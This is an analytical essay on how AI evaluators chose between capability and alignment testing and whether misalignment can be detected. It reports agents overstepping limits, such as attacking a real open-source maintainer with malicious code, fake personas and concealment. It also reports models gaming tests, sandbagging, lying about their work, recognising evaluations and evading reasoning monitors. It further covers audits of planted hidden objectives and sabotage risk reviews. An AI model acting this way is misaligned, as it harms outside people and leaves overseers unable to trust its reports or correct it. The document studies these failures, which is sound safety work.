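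The institute has a different funder and a much broader remit than METR, but it also thought replication worth measuring. An interest in replication is therefore not a sign of beliefs peculiar to METR. However, the institute did not reach this view in isolation, since it already used METR's format for test tasks.

By 2026 UK AISI was also testing alignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. In later tests, AISI examined cases where models continued sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview's private reasoning did not match its outward conduct in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models.

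### A hacking test that became a study of alignment

The institute's most striking evidence about alignment came from a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. The comparison used seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the testers had left the internet open so that agents could download tools. They had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the most the models could do. On July 28 the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

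An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to solve its puzzle through a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted malicious code and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

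Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates come from unusual conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute said it had previously been unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. Its capability test had thus relied on a mistaken assumption about alignment.

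Mythos 5 called its victims "personas" during the attack, so it may have thought they were fictional. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by rerunning the episode in a simulation. A model can only handle a limited amount of text, so during long tasks software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the rules.

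With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's arguments were often poor. It frequently inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses an AI assistant would have the same file. All the plainly invalid arguments the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training had favored finishing the task, but they did not know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

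To see how common the behavior was, the researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
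| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low scores have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack if it were more capable or the target were easier. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. But the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and the researchers could not tell whether the newer models were better aligned or only more alert to tests. At the other end of the table, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% may not carry over to real systems. Rates also depend heavily on the scenario. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations.

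This history roughly fits the sufficiency explanation. AISI (2026) said the investigation mattered beyond testing because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. However, AISI had begun its sabotage tests before the incident, and any evaluator would have had to explain afterwards what had gone wrong.

For the investigation, the researchers read the models' full private reasoning and exchanged findings with Anthropic. Such cooperation is not guaranteed, even for a government institute. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, between the incident and the published investigation, without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The institute still tested the model in time for the investigation. The institute is also sharing the transcripts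 of the July incident with METR, which will review them independently. METR has a separate agreement to investigate other incidents involving Claude, which allows Anthropic employees to share confidential information.

### SecureBio and biological misuse

SecureBio worries about what a malicious person could do with a model that follows instructions well, so it did not need a view on alignment to choose what to evaluate.

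With the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, it published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. The questions are about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the same questions they answered. This kind of help is useful for developing vaccines as well as making weapons.

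Developers took up the tests quickly. SecureBio, which also assesses some models before release, says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited them in documents about major releases or in their risk frameworks. It does not claim to know how much a higher score raises the danger outside the test, and it made that question a focus of its work in 2026.

Open Philanthropy funded SecureBio through two programs. The biosecurity program gave $4 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — General Support*, 2024), and the AI program funded a comparison of models with groups of virologists working together. SecureBio also works on the early detection of new pathogens. When it accepted a grant restricted to that work, it stressed that its AI team had separate leadership and budgets and judged models solely on their merits.

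A virology test also leaves out intentions, in this case those of the model's users. SecureBio measures what a model adds to terrorists' abilities because it knows how to measure that, while police and intelligence services look for people who intend harm. Nobody infers that SecureBio thinks terrorists are impossible to detect. Similarly, METR may test replication because it knows how to measure it, rather than because it thinks misalignment is impossible to detect, although no established institution was already looking for misaligned models.

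### Speculative dangers and present ones

Some critics object to most of this work, by any evaluator. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, argues that attention to hypothetical dangers obscures harms that are already happening. *Mind the Gap* (2024), which she wrote with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, says that debate about AI and national security had focused on whether models might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI to conduct surveillance and select targets, where mistakes can kill civilians.

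That paper is aimed more at weapons tests like SecureBio's than at METR. But its argument applies at least as strongly to autonomous replication, which was further from what models could do in 2024 than answering questions about viruses was.

Evaluators usually answer the charge that testing for autonomy displaced testing for misuse by saying that they have divided the work, as Barnes did when she left biological weapons to other groups. This is a fairly good answer to that charge. The British institute tested for misuse from the beginning, SecureBio did little else, and the Audacious Project's grant for Canary included about $21 million for RAND, which mainly tests for misuse.

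The division of labor is a weaker answer to Khlaaf, because it covers only the work that some evaluator takes on, and none of these evaluators took on military targeting. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the evaluator with the broadest public mandate moved further from present harms.

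Work on autonomy may not have caused this neglect. Many of METR's early supporters came from circles that worried about catastrophe, and without METR they would probably have funded something else in the same field. Khlaaf's concern is more plausible when applied to officials' time, which is harder to replace than donors' money.

The July 2026 incident also makes it less accurate to call autonomy risks speculative. AISI said this was the first time it had seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The agent targeted and reached real people, although it was running in a test with the usual safeguards switched off.

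### What predicts the choice?

| Organization | First target | Main funders | Access | Stated view of alignment difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Replication and related capabilities | Private donors and foundations | Early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, with limits; much deeper by 2026 | Testing alignment is hard but not "doomed" |
| Apollo Research | Deception and the abilities it requires | Open Philanthropy | No agreed access to unreleased models at launch | Capable models will fool behavioral tests, but detection is tractable |
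| AI Security Institute | Misuse, safeguards and autonomy | British government | Models with filters switched off; full private reasoning by 2026 | Little said at first; by 2026, found alignment failures in several companies' models |
| SecureBio | Biological misuse | Open Philanthropy, among others | Some models before release | Not needed for its case |

An evaluator's funder is a poor guide to what it evaluates. Open Philanthropy paid for work on deception at Apollo Research and on viruses at SecureBio, and between those grants it excluded alignment from its program for agent benchmarks. This does not refute the demand explanation, because a funder may want different grantees to do different jobs. The publicly funded evaluator had the longest list of dangers, but that is a single case.

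Access to models doesn't explain the evaluators' choices any better. METR could test unreleased models in early 2023 and measured their capabilities. Apollo Research had no such arrangement, yet it chose to study deception, the subject for which it expected to need the deepest access.

METR and Apollo Research started from the most similar views of any pair. Both feared that a capable model could pretend to be aligned, and both thought researchers could do something about it. The detection explanation therefore does not easily account for their different choices.

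Two factors outside the table explain the evaluators' choices better. The first is expertise, which easily explains SecureBio's choice and explains Apollo Research's fairly well, since Apollo's first technical staff all had experience in interpretability or evaluations. It explains METR's less well, because METR came out of an alignment research center and could have chosen either focus. The second is how each organization wanted to use its results. METR was drafting rules for companies to adopt, which fits the agreement explanation, while Apollo Research wanted to audit individual models for deception and did not need a trigger that skeptics would accept.

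Four organizations are too few to establish either pattern. If exactly one of the four has a trait that is unrelated to their choices, there is still a one-in-four chance that it is Apollo Research, the only one to start with deception. An observer who checks three such traits, each independent of the others, has a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of finding at least one that seems to explain the choice.

In 2023 Apollo Research started by studying an alignment failure, raised more than a million dollars for the work and had a result within six months. This one case is enough to show that neither the state of the science nor a complete lack of willing funders forced METR to put capability first.

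The case is weaker evidence of what METR believed, because the evaluators did not choose independently. The British institute has funded METR and given Apollo Research a contract, and METR is now due to review the institute's incident. Apollo Research picked its subject knowing what ARC Evals was already doing, and said it wanted the field to have "somewhat uncorrelated" teams. If ARC Evals had started with deception, Apollo Research might well have tested replication.

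## Experiments on whether misalignment can be detected

The detection explanation is about what evaluators believed in 2022. Since 2025, researchers have tested more directly whether that belief was correct. They give a model a hidden flaw, then see whether people or programs that don't know what it is can find it.

### Audits of models with planted flaws

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, a program that grades a model's answers during training. Reward models make systematic mistakes, so a model with this objective will give a worse answer if it expects that answer to score higher. The researchers also trained the model to conceal the objective. Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model, without knowing how the researchers had trained it.

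The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found its hidden objective. Between them, they searched the data, probed the model's behavior and used interpretability tools. The fourth team, which could only send requests to the model and read its answers, did not find it.

This is encouraging for developers, who have their own models' weights and data, but less so for outside evaluators, because METR's access to GPT-4 and Claude in early 2023 was much closer to the fourth team's. Four teams is a very small sample, though, and the fourth might have failed even with access to the weights and data.

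In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. They trained 56 versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version slightly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Further training made the models much less likely to confess to their hidden behaviors. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

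| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations by an automated tester called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus the best tool that needs no access to the model's internals | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool made matters worse because the models began admitting to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. Other tools that read or altered the models' internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that worked without access to them. Lacking access to the weights was therefore a smaller handicap here than the human audits suggest. The training data may have mattered more than the weights in those audits, since none of AuditBench's tools gave the agent the data. But even the data can mislead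 an auditor. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) showed that training data that passed safety screening still made a model misaligned.

The averages combine very different results for different flaws. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Success also depended on how the models were trained. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group future models will resemble.

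A real misaligned model might be harder to catch than any of these. The researchers added each flaw through brief extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops gradually. But a stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 would probably have found more.

AuditBench also doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none, because every model in it had a planted flaw. Other results suggest that such false alarms are a serious problem. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports on a study in which AI models read the logs of other models' work. The auditing models caught about 98% of reward hacking, but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

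False alarms matter more when misbehavior is rare. Suppose 2% of a model's sessions contain serious misbehavior, and an auditor flags 98% of those sessions and 5% of the harmless ones. In 1,000 sessions, the auditor would raise about 20 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so people would have to check every alarm to find the three in ten that were real.

### Models that recognize a test

In these audits, the researchers decided what the models would hide. A more capable model might detect a test on its own and change its behavior in response.

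In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked models to classify them. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI agents explored 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task was obviously a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. This could undermine both kinds of test, since a model trying to look safe would behave well on the alignment tests and do badly on the capability tests.

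Recognizing a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for signs of this inside its own models. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of alignment tests, and a second model scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tested model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

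cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no indication of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or by how much. This is a reasonable complaint. If the model merely became more cautious in 43% of transcripts, the test results would still be roughly right. If it would otherwise have sabotaged something, they would be worthless.

A small experiment suggests how much a model's behavior can change when it is told that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. In one condition, the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the statement and 53% with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% to 7%.

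The experiment took only a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But the rest of the post shows how misleading a staged test could become. On a larger set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, a third as often as Opus 5.5, which at first suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem. A closer look at the transcripts showed that Fable 5.2 had sometimes lied about what its code did. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a weakness in its scoring. Overall, it seemed to lie and exploit weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and its behavior had changed most in situations that looked like traps.

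Building traps into real software can make them less obvious. Google DeepMind's *AutoHoney* automatically placed honeypots in four collections of working code. The researchers also gave the models a goal that conflicted with their instructions. Even an arbitrary goal, such as promoting mechanical pencils, led to a good deal of scheming. Awareness of being tested usually reduced it, but some models schemed even though they had recognized the test. Because the researchers supplied the goals, the results are evidence of how models act on a misaligned goal, but provide little evidence of how often models acquire one.

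Apollo Research saw something similar when it tested Meta's Muse Spark. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that the model mentioned being tested more often than any other Apollo Research had studied. In its reasoning, it named Apollo Research and METR and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still acted covertly in some of them, and it also sandbagged to remain in use.

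### Why a clean result can mean so little

In this invented example, an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model passes her test 95% of the time. A misaligned model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognize the test, and 95% of the time if it does, because it then behaves just as an aligned model would. The last two columns are calculated from these numbers using Bayes' rule.

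| Chance that a misaligned model recognizes the test | Chance that it passes | Chance of misalignment after a pass | Chance of misalignment after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 6.3% | 49% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 9.3% | 22% |
| 100% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

If a misaligned model would recognize the test nine times out of ten, a pass lowers the evaluator's estimated probability of misalignment only from 10% to 9.3%. A failure still more than doubles that probability, so the test remains worth running to catch misalignment even when a pass offers little reassurance.

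The table assumes that recognizing a test changes a model's behavior completely. In peralice's experiment, recognition hardly changed Fable 5.1's behavior, so a test of that model would have remained informative even if it had known about the test. Misalignment is therefore harder to detect in some models than in others, and it can become much harder to detect from one release to the next.

### Training against covert behavior

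A model trained not to behave covertly may pass more tests because it has become more honest, or only because it has become better at noticing tests. Apollo Research and OpenAI ran into this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025).

Researchers taught OpenAI's models a set of principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or sandbagging, and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. They then ran 26 tests that differed considerably from the training. OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterward.

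The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be taking an alignment test. Covert behavior became less common when the researchers increased the models' awareness of this and more common when they reduced it. The researchers concluded that this awareness might explain at least part of the improvement.

This is a strong result about detection as well as training. The two companies had the models, their private reasoning and control over the training, far more than the fourth team had in the hidden-objective audits. They still could not determine how much of the improvement was real.

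They could notice the problem only because the models wrote down their suspicions. Such written reasoning has been useful evidence so far. In August 2025, METR found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all struggled to evade monitors that read their reasoning. But two months later, its researchers reported that small models could learn to evade larger monitors. In April 2026, they gave four models a little extra training in following instructions about how to reason. On unfamiliar tasks, the models' average success rate at controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That is still low, but it suggests that developers could accidentally make this evidence less reliable.

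### Looking outside the test

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by studying what models do in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect it is being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which people used AI agents to write software. Severe cases of an agent misrepresenting its success appeared in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of evading monitoring also appeared in about 2%. Some agents claimed reviewer approval they had never received. Another said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert.

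These rates can't be compared directly with those from honeypots, because most real sessions offer little temptation. They also include only misbehavior that left visible traces. But they show that anyone who has the logs can easily find some misalignment without inventing a fictional company.

Most of the logs that matter belong to AI companies. In 2023, Apollo Research expected to need deep access to models' internals. It now thinks that outside testers need to work within the companies, and its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need the same access as employees. The paper's reasons why testing a finished model is not enough include evaluation awareness and the fact that serious problems can arise long before a model is finished, as they did before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026.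 Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is trying to become an embedded evaluator, but the hidden-objective audits and the anti-scheming study both support the conclusion.

The belief behind the detection explanation, that misalignment is hard to detect, is therefore partly true. Detecting it with behavioral tests alone is hard, and probably getting harder for the most capable models. Researchers with good access to a model have detected it several times, but mostly in models that had been given flaws on purpose or that made little effort to hide what they were doing.

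### Sandbagging

The detection explanation also needs capability tests to be more trustworthy than alignment tests. Sandbagging is the most obvious threat to them.

In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the British institute, tested whether sandbagging can be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify them. The second team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones, and access to the models' answers alone was not enough.

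However, training solved much of the problem. After the researchers trained the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the task, the models consistently performed at their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability test, because an evaluator testing whether a model can replicate needs its best performance, and can get it without knowing why the first attempt was poor.

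This is evidence that evaluators can force a model to reveal a hidden ability but not a hidden goal, an asymmetry that would make the detection view consistent. The evidence is limited to tasks that someone can demonstrate and to models that researchers had taught to sandbag. In the log-reading study that OpenTools describes, AI auditors caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging, but all the cases were also synthetic.

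When evaluators don't have permission to train a model, they have to look at its intentions. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had to decide whether the scores reflected the model's real ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Barnes had thought deliberate sandbagging implausible in the models of 2024, but a year later METR's capability result depended partly on evidence about the model's intentions and partly on information from OpenAI.

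### A model that cheated too much to measure

A model's score can also overstate its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a mild case, from a test of finding obscure information on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the test and obtained the test's answers, so a correct response no longer showed that it could do the research.

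Cheating caused METR much more trouble in June 2026, when it tried to estimate a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test suite had over 100 coding tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden strategy, and METR (2026) detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

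| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and the top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. No way of scoring the cheating attempts is obviously correct. Counting them as failures understates the model's ability if it could have completed the task honestly, but it might have cheated because it was stuck. Leaving the attempts out avoids this question, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

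METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress, so it was relying partly on a forecast instead of the measurement. The spread between the numbers makes it harder to set a capability trigger that people who disagree can accept, because a skeptic could cite 11 hours and a worried person 270 hours from the same runs.

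The cheating was also an alignment failure, and METR had to decide how to treat it before it could measure the model's ability. METR had set out to test capability, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models, but it learned a good deal about the model's tendencies too. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents in which the model had misbehaved and tried to conceal it.

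METR found this somewhat reassuring because if OpenAI was catching and reporting overt misbehavior, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It could not check this with an ordinary pre-release test, which doesn't give evaluators deep enough access to the company's systems.

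The warning is more convincing than the reassurance, because catching clumsy misbehavior shows only that monitoring works on clumsy misbehavior. A model capable of a serious plot might be much more careful about it than about cheating on a coding task. In some of the incidents, a model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence, so the monitors had already encountered an early form of the problem. Together, the two arguments put METR in a difficult position, because visible faults are a sign that detection works, while their absence could mean either that the model is better or that detection has stopped working.

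### Capabilities that are harder to measure

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues, including Barnes, reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR had added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one of the open-ended tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

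One difficulty is calibrating long tasks, because few experts will spend weeks on a problem so that METR can time them. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite that January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated how much such uncertainty matters. The rate at which time horizons double is fairly robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves are not. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every seven months, an error of that size equals about eight months of progress. A forecaster may be able to tolerate this,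 but a company that has promised to stop at a particular level of ability needs to know the level accurately.

Human working time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For tasks longer than half an hour, working time comes close to the even scale that Barnes wanted, but for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes it does not.

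Even a precise time horizon might be a poor measure of how well AI does real work. METR found in March 2026 that the maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The projections used an index of other benchmarks to extend METR's results, so the gap comes from the extrapolation as well as from METR's tasks.

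### When both kinds of test are unreliable

Alignment tests and capability tests both now have serious problems, so the detection explanation holds only if evaluators think alignment tests are considerably less reliable for the particular models they are testing.

For weak models, evaluators had good grounds to trust capability tests more than alignment tests. Suppose a model's measured time horizon is five minutes but the true figure is 24 times longer, which is the ratio between the highest and lowest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The true horizon would be two hours, still far too short for the model to carry out a research program or keep itself running on rented servers. Large errors in capability tests are therefore tolerable while a model is far from dangerous. Alignment tests have no such margin, because a model that behaves well in 99 situations may still behave badly in the hundredth.

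Capability tests have a much smaller advantage for the most capable models. Researchers can still draw out some hidden abilities with training. But when an error of a few months' progress could put a model on either side of a threshold, a test can no longer clearly show that the model is below it, which is what made capability tests attractive. The case for putting capability first therefore depended mostly on the models being weak, which is the premise of the sufficiency explanation.

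### What anyone could have known in 2022

Almost none of this evidence existed when ARC Evals made its plan. Apollo Research first presented its insider-trading experiment in 2023, Marks and colleagues published the hidden-objective audits in March 2025, and most measurements of evaluation awareness are from 2025 and 2026. In 2022, people who predicted that a capable model would recognize tests and behave well in them had only a theoretical argument, and people who expected researchers to find ways of catching such a model had no data either. Both predictions were reasonable at the time, and later experiments have supported parts of each.

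The difficulty of detecting misalignment therefore doesn't show that evaluators chose capability tests because they foresaw that difficulty. They could have made the right choice for other reasons. ARC Evals also had little practical reason to worry about evaluation awareness in the models it was testing, since a model as confused as text-davinci-003 could not have kept up a pretense. Alignment tests may even have been most trustworthy then, when models were too weak for the results to matter much.

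The earlier example of Bayes' rule left open whether evaluators who distrusted detection might have turned to alignment work because the methods had improved. The dates help answer this. METR was already beginning its alignment and control work in February 2025, a month before the hidden-objective audits appeared, though it may have heard about unpublished results. But METR then expanded this work while its own researchers were finding that models could increasingly tell an alignment test from a capability test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had been waiting for alignment tests to become reliable.

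## How risk assessments weighed capability against alignment evidence

Since the summer of 2025, METR has carried out risk assessments that combine capability tests with evidence about models' goals and the safeguards around them. METR (2025) describes this work as growing out of its evaluations of individual models. By then, agents were far more capable than the earlier ones that had failed to open an email account, so inability alone was becoming a weaker argument for safety. The four explanations predict different behavior from evaluators in this situation, and the assessments show which evidence METR relied on.

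### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. They examined ways a model might cause such harm, such as poisoning its successors' training data or copying its own weights out of the company. For each one, they stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals and the company's chances of catching the sabotage. They had strong evidence against plans that required long, reliable and undetected work, but weaker evidence against harm from a single action.

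METR reviewed Anthropic's report with access to the unredacted text, an internal critique and some of the data behind the alignment tests. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

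The argument rested on three claims. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR fully accepted only the one about general ability, which was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It mostly agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals, but it had several doubts:

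- The model might have learned not to write down thoughts about misaligned goals.
- It might be able to recognize a test without any written reasoning, in which case good behavior on Anthropic's alignment tests would mean less.
- Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught, which could have taught the model to cheat more carefully.
- Auditors had found flaws that researchers planted in other models, but those flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so the result said little about subtle or rare ones.

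METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It explained that Opus 4's limited capabilities made the first three doubts less worrying, so the capability evidence made up for gaps in the alignment evidence.

In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued mainly that its training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its alignment assessment had found no evidence of any, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. Unreliability at long tasks was no longer one of its main claims, but Anthropic added that the model's limited ability to reason without writing out its thoughts and to carry out complex long-term plans would make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards.

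METR reviewed two versions of this report and published both reviews in March (METR, 2026). Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR also used its own time horizon estimate for the model and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment's results, and it knew of some mild misbehavior that the assessment had missed. Anthropic had also never specified how much misbehavior would count as evidence of dangerous goals.

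The evidence about ability had also become thin. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of employees to show the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own, and METR did not trust such a survey to reveal worrying new abilities. With both kinds of evidence in doubt, METR drew some of its confidence from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability.

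Anthropic later discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in an incident that January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during hacking tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, including the fourth case, which involved Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found these only in August while assembling material for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

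METR was referring to public use of the finished model, so the discovery does not contradict its review. But it shows that an incident can go unnoticed in a company's own records for seven months, which makes the absence of known incidents less reassuring.

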